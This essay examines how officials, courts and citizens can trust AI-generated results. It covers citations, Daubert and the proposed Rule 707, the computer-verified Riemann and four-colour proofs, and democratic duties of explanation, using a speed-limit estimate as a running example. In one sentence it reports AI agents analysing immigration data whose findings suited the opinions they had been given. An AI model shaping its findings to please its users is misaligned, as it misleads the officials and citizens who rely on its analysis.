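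In the invented example below, the driver starts out 70% confident that the report is true, and ten groups are qualified to check it. A group that checks it has an 80% chance of finding any fault, and nobody reports a fault in a true report. The last column shows how confident he should be if he hears of no faults.

| Situation | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The supplier keeps the data secret, so nobody can check | 70% |
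| The data are public, but each group has only a 2% chance of checking | 73% |
| A prize for finding faults raises that chance to 30% | 97% |
| The prize exists, but half the groups that find a fault keep quiet | 89% |
| The prize exists, but all ten groups miss the same fifth of all faults | 91% |

In the second row, a faulty report has a (1 − 0.02 × 0.8)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 85% chance of going undetected, so publishing the data does little good if hardly anyone looks at them. In the last row, adding more groups could not raise his confidence above about 92%, because none of them would catch the remaining faults.

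The Riemann proof, which strangers checked within a day, came close to meeting all these conditions, since anyone who found a flaw in it would have become famous. Spending a week checking a town's speed limits would bring little fame, so the ministry would have to pay people to do it. It should then publish who checked which claims and what they found. It should also publish how often each checker has rejected a report, because approval from someone who approves every report is no evidence that a report is correct.

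### What readers do with an AI's sources

A citation is the most familiar sign that a claim can be checked, but most readers don't use it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants often accepted an answer without looking at its references, and most were satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

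Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

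How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and told them to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth in accuracy at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, but ranked third in accuracy at 93.7%. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Six systems are too few to rule out a real link, but readers can't assume that the chatbot that cites sources most often is the most accurate.

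People seem to react to a citation as if someone had already checked it. For a public report, that may be roughly true. If only one reader in a hundred opens a source, a report with 10,000 readers still gets 100 checks, and a reader who finds a mistake can tell the others. A chatbot's answer to a private question often has only one reader, so if the driver asks a chatbot about speed limits at home and doesn't open the sources himself, probably nobody will.

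### Whether to defer to an AI

If an AI has a better record than any person, the driver might do best to accept its answers and ignore his own opinion. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about road safety he is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that reliability can make an AI an authority even if it has no beliefs, but does not think people should replace their own reasons with its answers. Users may assume that the AI has already considered what they know, and it may show no hesitation when it is wrong. Lange recommends treating its answer as one reason among others. A user should normally defer, but should hold back if the question is outside the area where people have tested the AI, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally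 reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the AI probably missed.

The driver may well be able to use the last exception. If he knows the town installed speed cameras in the same month as the new limit, and the report doesn't mention them, he has good reason to doubt its estimate and should tell the ministry. The other exceptions require information he is unlikely to have, so he still depends on whoever tests the AI. In 2025 Lange expected few systems to qualify as authorities. AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone doesn't give users a way to notice when it fails.

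Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists need more from AI than reliable results. On a widely held view, scientists have to trust each other as well as rely on each other's results. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so people can trust only someone who is able to take responsibility. Scientists can use an instrument they don't understand because they trust the people who designed it. But many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody fully understands, so Koskinen argues that nobody can take full responsibility for those results.

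The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue the opposite, that scientists may rely on a computation nobody can follow if tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen agrees that this is a good description of how scientists use AI, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. A system with a good record can also have hidden weaknesses. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster whatever else it showed. The researchers who designed the patch could not fully explain why it worked.

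Durán and Formanek have the better case on whether the driver may believe a result, because a reliable method is good evidence even if nobody answers for it. Koskinen's objection matters more when something goes wrong, and checkable outputs address part of it. No person can answer for how the AI arrived at its 25%, but the analyst can sign a statement that she obtained the files from the police, ran the code and got the same figure. If she lied, she has betrayed the driver's trust, and the ministry can dismiss her. Her signature covers only what she checked, so the ministry should publish the name of the person responsible beside each claim in the report, and leave the space blank where nobody has checked.

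## What courts require of experts whom judges cannot evaluate

A signed statement from the analyst would not be enough in a US court. A judge would first have to decide whether a jury may hear her testimony, and few judges could have done her analysis themselves. Courts have faced this problem for at least a century, and have mostly tried to screen experts by their methods rather than by whether their conclusions are right.

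### From general acceptance to reliable methods

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington in the early 1920s, wanted the jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court ruled the evidence inadmissible because the test had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under this rule, a judge only has to find out what the relevant experts think of a method, not evaluate the science. But the rule excludes sound methods that are new, and the result depends heavily on who counts as a relevant expert, since handwriting analysis, for example, is generally accepted if the court asks only handwriting analysts.

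The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), though some states, including New York and California, still use a version of it. The families of two boys with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and their own reanalysis of the published data.

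The Court told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether experts in the field accept it. The question about testing came partly from Popper's idea that a scientific theory must risk being wrong. The appeals court then excluded the families' evidence again, partly because their experts had reanalysed the data for the lawsuit and never published the results. In 2013 the US drug regulator approved the same combination of ingredients for morning sickness, so the courts had probably kept out a false claim.

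Two later cases completed the system. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited a study of infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too large, so judges can't ignore conclusions altogether. It also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore rule in opposite ways on similar evidence, and both rulings can stand. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to experts who are not scientists, in a case about an engineer who had judged by sight and touch why a tyre failed.

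These decisions now form the basis of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, its text has stated that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, many courts had treated the requirements as matters of weight, letting the jury hear doubtful testimony and decide how much to believe.

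### The speed-limit estimate under Rule 702

Suppose a US city lowers its speed limit, a delivery company sues, and the case depends on how many injuries the change prevents. The city wants the analyst to present the AI's estimate of a 25% fall in injuries.

| Requirement | What the city would have to show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The testimony will help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact | The estimate concerns streets like the ones in the case | This city has wider roads and less policing than the others |
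| (b) It rests on sufficient facts or data | The records came from the police, cover all 40 cities and count injuries the same way throughout | Some police forces stopped recording minor injuries |
| (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods | Statisticians use this kind of comparison, and it finds no effect when given false dates for the change | It mistakes recovery from a bad year for an effect of the limit |
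| (d) It applies those methods reliably to the case | The code runs, matches its description and gives similar results under other reasonable choices | The 25% depends on comparing each city with a single year |

The analyst would have trouble defending the 25% figure at the last step, so it would be better to offer the median of 14% and explain the range. The judge would only have to decide whether the method is good enough for a jury to hear about it, not whether 14% is right. The company's expert might pass the same test with an estimate of 3%.

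Requirement (a) can exclude a good estimate. Suppose a cyclist hurt in a crash sues a city that kept the old limit. If the lower limit would prevent 25% of injuries, and nothing else is known about the crash, the chance that it would have prevented hers is about 25%, well short of "more likely than not". The appeals court in *Daubert* reasoned similarly that unless a drug at least doubles the risk of a defect, most of the affected children whose mothers took it would have had the defect anyway.

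Passing all four requirements is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each only has to be *more likely than not*, while the expert's argument needs all of them to hold. If a judge considers (b), (c) and (d) separately and is 70% confident in each, the chance that all three hold is only 34% if they are independent.

The city doesn't have to explain how the AI works, because the analyst can testify about the data, the code and the alternative analyses. The log matters more than such an explanation, since the company's lawyer would certainly ask how many other analyses the AI had tried.

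### How well judges do it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who partly dissented in *Daubert*, said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges wouldn't know either. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* criteria in a study published in 2001. Most judges considered falsifiability and error rates useful in deciding what to admit, but only 6% gave answers that showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% did so for error rates. The figures were 71% for peer review and 82% for general acceptance, the two factors that let a judge rely on other people's opinions.

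In 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested whether judges can recognise a bad study, which may not require knowing how to define an error rate. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of psychological evidence in a harassment case. In some versions the study was sound, and in others it had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no clear difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence, so their screening did very little to keep out flawed studies. A real trial has an opposing expert to point out such flaws, so the experiment may make judges look worse than they are in practice.

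Forensic science shows what can happen when that opposition is weak. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed methods that US courts had accepted for decades, including the comparison of fingerprints, bite marks, hairs and bullets. It concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, none had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology looked for studies measuring how often examiners were wrong. It accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but found that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Examiners had often told juries that the method was practically infallible. The council found no good evidence that bite-mark comparison worked and thought it unlikely ever to work.

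By 2016, error rates had been on the *Daubert* list for 23 years, but courts had mostly admitted these forensic methods without asking for their error rates. Many judges relied on earlier rulings admitting the same kind of evidence, so one lenient decision led to others. The Justice Department declined to adopt the 2016 review's recommendations on what courts should admit, and most courts kept admitting fingerprint and bullet comparisons, sometimes with limits on what the examiner could claim.

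*Daubert* seems to have had more effect in civil cases than in criminal ones. In surveys by Carol Krafka and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center, the share of federal judges who had admitted all the expert testimony in their most recent civil trial without limits fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998. Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of RAND studied 399 federal opinions in civil cases and found that judges rejected more of the challenged evidence after *Daubert*, but that the rejection rate fell after mid-1997. Lawyers may have learned which evidence would pass, though it is hard to tell from opinions whether they brought better evidence or just presented it better. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues found little change in admission rates in 693 criminal appeals. In 2000 Michael Risinger reported that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants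 almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's experts.

Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon found in 2005 that whether a state followed *Frye* or *Daubert* made no clear difference to civil defendants. They measured how often defendants moved cases to federal court, which should happen more where the state's own test is more lenient. Published opinions are not a fair sample of all rulings, but the contrast between civil and criminal cases suggests that the opponent's resources matter at least as much as the wording of the test. A drug company can pay several statisticians to attack a study, while a poor defendant may not be able to afford one.

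### AI evidence without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If an expert has used an AI, the other side can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes how this went badly for an expert who had used ChatGPT to help write his report. But a party could instead offer the AI's output through an employee who typed in the question and knows nothing about how the system works. The committee worked on this gap for three years.

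During an early discussion, one of its members, Judge Richard Sullivan, said that AI was reaching a point where no witness could explain how the machine learns, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. That would not make the AI unreliable, but it would rule out the usual *Daubert* analysis.

The committee proposed Rule 707 as a solution. Under the rule, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702 if the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, although the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, told Bloomberg Government that nobody yet knew whether it should become law (*Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*).

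By the deadline in February 2026, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" covered far too much. The exemption was also unclear. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, pointed out that the committee's explanatory note gave a mercury thermometer as an example of an exempt instrument, although a thermometer reading isn't machine-generated.

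A more serious objection was that the rule might let in the evidence it was meant to keep out. The law journal article *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) reports that Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which speaks for companies and their lawyers, predicted that courts would treat the rule as permission to admit AI evidence without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that favours free enterprise, also expected the rule to encourage unreliable evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers, however, supported the rule on the grounds that it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny human experts face (ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

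People also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. The Justice Department thought it did not and preferred no rule. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. One of them, Nicole Owens, distinguished software that copies the contents of a phone from an AI that analyzes the copy and infers how people are connected. The AI does an expert's work, and at present a judge could admit its conclusions through a witness who can't explain them.

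On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward, but it settled on a preferred redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side fair notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

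Under the note to the redraft, judges should consider whether the system was tested in conditions like those of the case, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether the other side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, judges should in most cases exclude the answer, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing that it is rarely wrong. Most of these criteria would suit a ministry equally well.

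This last provision is close to the view of Durán and Formanek, who think people may rely on a process they can't follow if it has proved reliable. This standard works best for repeated tasks with known answers, such as matching faces, because researchers can count the mistakes. Nobody has an error rate for an AI's estimates of the effects of speed limits, because the true effects are unknown. Data and code that an expert can defend in court are more useful for those estimates.

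Rule 707 was not adopted, but accounts differ on what happened to it. Proskauer, a law firm, writes in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, sent the rule back for revision at its meeting on 3 and 4 June. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had reported in May that it was not recommending action and would study the redraft further, and Baker Botts, another law firm, also writes that the proposal never advanced. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

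The advisory committee planned to discuss the redraft with technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn, along with a separate draft rule on deepfakes. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and discussed deepfakes first. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that a lawyer from OpenAI told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI-made images in future. The draft deepfake rule would require a party that calls an item a deepfake to offer some evidence first. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

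Such disputes seem rare so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that just 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced one, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as edging towards shelving the AI rules, amid disagreement over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

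### Hearsay and Ontario's draft rules

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has proposed an alternative based on hearsay law. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. An AI's report raises a similar concern, and excluding such reports by default would answer those who fear that Rule 707 would encourage parties to use them.

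The federal hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so courts would need a new rule or a new interpretation to apply them to an AI. The advisory committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and an AI can't be cross-examined. Many of the exceptions also depend on human circumstances, such as a dying person's supposed lack of reasons to lie. A judge would still need a reliability test to decide which AI statements to admit, and would probably ask much the same questions as under Rule 702.

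In Canada, Ontario has drafted civil rules for AI-generated evidence. Like Rule 707, they would require the party offering the evidence to show that it is reliable. With separate rules, courts don't have to treat an AI as either a witness or an instrument, but judges still have to decide how much proof of reliability is enough.

### What a public debate lacks

The speed-limit debate will have many opponents, but a court gives an opponent rights that a critic of the ministry may not have. The company suing the city can demand the data and the code, and it probably will because it has money at stake. Residents who want the lower limit, or drivers who don't, may each have too little at stake to hire a statistician. The criminal cases suggest that a test of reliability works less well when one side can't afford to use it.

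Public debate has nothing quite like cross-examination. A witness has to answer the question under oath, while a minister or an AI company can ignore it or answer an easier one. An AI can't be punished for lying, but an evaluator can check its answers for consistency for far longer than any human witness would tolerate. The redraft's note similarly suggests that an opponent might discredit an AI's output by showing earlier inconsistencies. The official could run such checks before accepting the report, then publish the results.

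Courts also have to reach a decision. A judge can't wait ten years for better accident records, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Public debates can continue indefinitely, and people rarely agree on who bears that burden. Supporters of the lower limit may think drivers should have to show that 50 km/h is safe, while opponents may think the city should have to show that 30 km/h saves lives. If the evidence is weak, both sides can claim to have won. The ministry can set a date for deciding and state in advance which side has to prove what, though choosing who bears the burden is partly a value judgement.

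The largest difference is that a judge can stop a jury from hearing a bad estimate, but by the time an official examines the 25% estimate, the bus driver has already heard it on the news. Judges have screened evidence poorly even with two sides to help them, so nobody should have the power to keep the estimate from him. The ministry can still apply a test like Rule 702 to the evidence it relies on, and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each estimate so that others can challenge them.

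## Making public decisions on results that are verified but not understood

A ministry could put an AI's estimate through a test like Rule 702, accept it, and still not know why it is true. Mathematicians have argued for half a century about results that are verified but not understood, in a field where bad data is not a concern.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check. No mathematician could check that work by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was accepting a new kind of proof. An ordinary proof is surveyable,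 meaning a mathematician can read all of it and see that the conclusion follows. The four-colour proof had a gap that only a computer's result could fill, and Tymoczko compared relying on that result to relying on an experiment.

Tymoczko also imagined Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician who publishes many ordinary proofs, then starts leaving out steps, writing that he has verified them but they are too long to print. The other Martians trust him, and eventually "Simon says" counts as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

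An official who accepts an AI's answer because the AI has a good record is in the Martians' position. She is no longer in that position if she can check the answer herself. Duede and Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the opacity of language models is an obstacle to gaining mathematical knowledge from them, but that a proof checker which automates human ways of checking can remove that obstacle.

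The Riemann proof passed checks of this kind within a day, but they didn't explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark to The Register: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading the 17 million lines of code would take more than 13 working years. The prose version would be little help. It is about 60,000 pages long, according to Levent Alpöge, who has admitted that the stated length of 250,000 pages was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

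De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check the argument alone instead of relying on anyone's testimony, and because proofs contain ideas that other mathematicians can use. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg took a similar view a year before the Riemann proof appeared, saying that he would not count a huge Lean file as a proof and did not care whether one existed.

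The point about testimony is weaker. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a checker on the Riemann proof without taking a mathematician's word for it, though they have to rely on the software. The point about ideas is much stronger, because nobody can learn anything from a file that nobody can follow. People may want a better proof even when they have long accepted the existing one. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians recently gained new insights into graphs by returning to the four-colour problem, 50 years after Appel and Haken solved it.

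In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two stages most, so proofs may pile up at the later ones. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying. If the people who produced a result can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it, Tao would not publish it, and would call the proof incomplete even if a computer had verified it.

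Tao also warns against explanations that read too smoothly. Human authors tend to slow down at the steps they found hard, which shows readers where to take care, but AI-written text can lack these signs. An AI's summary of the speed-limit report could likewise present the doubtful choice of baseline as smoothly as the arithmetic.

Some of this digestion has gone quickly. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. Within days, as McBurnett describes, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code to about 300,000 lines, Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page exposition written by three AI systems, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps he still takes on trust. None of this amounts to the understanding Tao wants, but Adriazola's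 list is a good model for a ministry because it shows readers exactly where the explanation stops.

A ministry also has a practical reason for wanting explanations, one that doesn't apply to a number theorist. A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would hold everywhere, even if nobody understood it. A 14% fall in injuries across 40 cities may depend on narrow streets, or on police who enforce the speed limit. An official who doesn't know what caused the fall can't tell whether to expect it in a city with wide roads and few patrols.

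### Whether citizens are owed reasons

The city will fine people who drive at 45 km/h under the new limit. Many political philosophers think that this kind of power must be justified by reasons that the people subject to it could accept. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), called these public reasons. They may draw on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science, as long as these are not controversial. A theorem that several independent checkers have accepted probably qualifies. The 14% estimate may not, since statisticians still disagree about the baseline. Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, so it might not cover a speed limit, but other philosophers have extended it to every law the state enforces.

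In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but denies that those people should therefore rule. Estlund's reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably suspect that any group of experts has biases that nobody has identified yet. They can reasonably suspect the same of an AI, especially since the agents that analysed immigration data reached findings that suited the opinions they had been given.

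Estlund objects to rule by experts, and a ministry that uses an AI's estimate as advice has not put the AI in charge. But there is less difference between advising and ruling if officials can't evaluate the advice and always follow it. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) adapts Estlund's argument to decisions that rely on algorithms. It argues that legitimate procedures should let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that reliance on complicated algorithms reduces both. Governments could refuse to use such systems, which would mean giving up better decisions, or people could try to keep up with them, for instance by working in partnership with machines. Danaher doubted that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

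Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) gives the argument a form that suits the ministry's case. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. It is permissible to exercise power over people only if the right body does so by the right procedures.
2. This condition includes publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether the body and its procedures are the right ones.
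3. They can find this out only if those in power can explain how they reach their decisions, including how they use computers.
4. A government acting on an AI's result that nobody understands can't give such an explanation.
5. Such a government therefore exercises power impermissibly.

The fourth premise applies Lazar's argument to verified results, and it is the easiest to doubt. The ministry doesn't know how the AI came up with its comparison of 40 cities. But it can explain who asked for the estimate, where the data came from, what the comparison does, why the official replaced 25% with 14%, and who decided that the benefit was worth the lost time. A competent citizen could judge from this whether the ministry had used its power properly. If "explanation" means an account of this kind, the fourth premise is false for the speed limit. If it means an account of the AI's own reasoning, the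 third premise requires too much, because citizens don't need that account any more than they need to know what made a scientist think of an experiment.

Suppose an AI designs a benefits system with 5,000 interacting rules, and a trial in randomly chosen towns shows that it raises employment by two percentage points, but nobody can work out why. The trial is good evidence that the rules raise employment, but they might do so by making life so difficult for people with chronic illnesses that some take jobs they can't do. Many citizens would consider that an abuse of power. The government could check how ill people fared in the trial, but only if it thought to look, and there may be other affected groups that nobody thinks to check. Until someone can explain how the rules raise employment, citizens can't tell whether the government is treating them acceptably.

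A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion about a real system, SyRI, which combined data from several government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. Without the indicators, nobody outside government could determine whether SyRI was singling out people for being poor or having a migrant background.

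### What defenders of such decisions can answer

Governments have long acted on processes that no single person can survey. Schliesser traces the problem to Rousseau, who noticed that the ruler of a nation can't watch over it directly and has to rely on officials. The ruler can't see what the officials are doing either, so brings in inspectors and censuses, which are also hard to survey. Physicists have long used simulations whose steps nobody could follow in practice. Regulators approve drugs because trials show they are safe and effective, though scientists still debate, for example, exactly how paracetamol relieves pain.

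These precedents show that understanding is not always necessary, but they differ from the ministry's case in two ways. Drivers can't opt out of a speed limit the way a patient can refuse paracetamol. In a bureaucracy, somebody usually understands each part, so an inquiry can question the official responsible, but an AI's result may include steps that no person has understood.

A second reply is that people can contest a result without understanding it. The bus driver who knows about the new speed cameras has a good objection to the estimate, even if he can't follow the statistics. A critic can find a city missing from the data, or show that the forecast for the ten towns failed. This works best for objections to the data or the outcome. It is hard to object to a method's assumptions unless somebody can state them.

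Refusing to act also harms people. If the lower limit would prevent 17 injuries a year in the city, about 17 preventable injuries happen each year the council waits for a better explanation. The people injured could reasonably ask what justified the delay, and if the evidence was strong, not being able to explain the result would be a poor reason.

### How the Netherlands costs election programmes

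Dutch voters already receive calculations that few of them could follow. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a government agency with a tradition of independence, has assessed parties' election programmes since 1986. The number of parties taking part rose from three that year to eleven in 2017. Each participating party submits its plans as detailed measures. The bureau's economists question the party about anything vague, then use their models to estimate the effects on the budget, household incomes and employment. The party can revise its plans after seeing preliminary results, and the bureau publishes its estimates before the vote.

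Frits Bos and Coen Teulings, who both worked at the bureau, reviewed 25 years of this practice in *Evaluating Election Platforms* (2012). They considered it useful because parties have to be specific, voters can compare programmes on the same assumptions, and parties find it harder to promise tax cuts that supposedly pay for themselves. The costings also give parties a shared set of figures when they negotiate a coalition. Many rival parties have volunteered for the assessment, which suggests that they consider the bureau fair, or at least think voters would punish them for staying away.

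Critics object that parties learn to write programmes that do well in the models. A cut in unemployment benefits appears in the tables as higher long-run employment, whereas the gains from better schools take decades and are hard to model. The published figures can also look more certain than they are. In September 2008 the bureau expected the Dutch economy to grow by just over 1% the next year, but it shrank by nearly 4%. This shows how far off a respected model can be, though not that the bureau was unusually bad, since most forecasters missed the financial crisis.

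The costings have almost no record of accuracy. Dutch governments are coalitions, so no party carries out its whole programme, and nobody can compare the bureau's estimates for that programme with what happened. The costings' authority rests on the bureau's reputation, its published methods and the freedom of parties to dispute them. Voters can also ignore the costings. In 2023 the Party for Freedom won more seats than any other party without submitting its programme for costing.

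The precedent supports using an AI's estimates as advice that rivals can challenge and voters can disregard. It gives less support to using results that nobody understands, because the bureau's economists can explain why their model links lower benefits to higher employment, and a party that thinks the link is too strong can attack that assumption in public. If a simpler model's estimates are about as accurate as the AI's on new data, the ministry should use the simpler model, because people can understand and challenge its assumptions.

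### What makes people accept a decision

People's attitudes depend heavily on what the AI would do. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, most Americans accepted some role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most thought it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), by Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, describes an experiment on AI in taxation, welfare and policing. When people read that AI made an agency more efficient, they trusted the agency more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions emphasised that decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. This is good evidence that people care about these problems once they hear about them, but weaker evidence that solving them would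 restore trust.

Explanations and appeals seem to improve different things. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about automated decisions on loan applications. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight of the system made no clear difference. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared giving reasons with giving outsiders access to the algorithm, for a refused visa and for a suspicion of welfare fraud. Giving reasons increased trust more than giving access did, though the effects were not consistent across the two situations. A ministry that publishes only its code may therefore gain little trust, even though publishing it makes an independent check possible.

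People also care about the content of a decision. Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan (2024) let people choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but people rated the humans' decisions more favourably. They tolerated outcomes they disagreed with if some principle of fairness could explain them, but reacted very badly to outcomes that fitted no such principle.

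None of these studies measures whether a decision is legitimate. In a small 2019 experiment, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust in a system as genuine ones. A government could therefore use such explanations to win acceptance without making the citizens Lazar describes any better able to judge whether it was using its power properly.

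### Choosing a procedure

A duty to explain therefore has to specify what counts as an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such customers have a right to learn how the system actually used their data, in terms they can understand. Giving them a complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be. People can test that kind of explanation, for instance by submitting a second application with a higher income.

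The ministry could require the same of a policy estimate by having the AI state which facts would reverse its conclusion, as Marchal and colleagues recommend. An analyst can then change those facts in the data and see whether the conclusion reverses. This test is a better safeguard than a fluent account of the AI's reasoning. For decisions about individuals, such as refusing a benefit, the requirement should be strict, because the person affected needs to know what to dispute. For a general rule supported by strong evidence, a partial explanation may be enough if it identifies the steps nobody understands.

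Delaying a decision gives people time to find a better explanation, but the delay is justified only if the explanation could change the decision. A three-month delay would mean about four more injuries in the city. That might be reasonable if analysts expect to learn in that time whether the limit works without extra police patrols, which the city can't afford. Waiting indefinitely for complete understanding would not be reasonable. People and AI systems shortened the Riemann proof quickly, which suggests that analysts could make good progress by a fixed deadline. However, the people working on the proof had a proof checker to confirm that the shorter version was still correct, and no such tool exists for a policy explanation.

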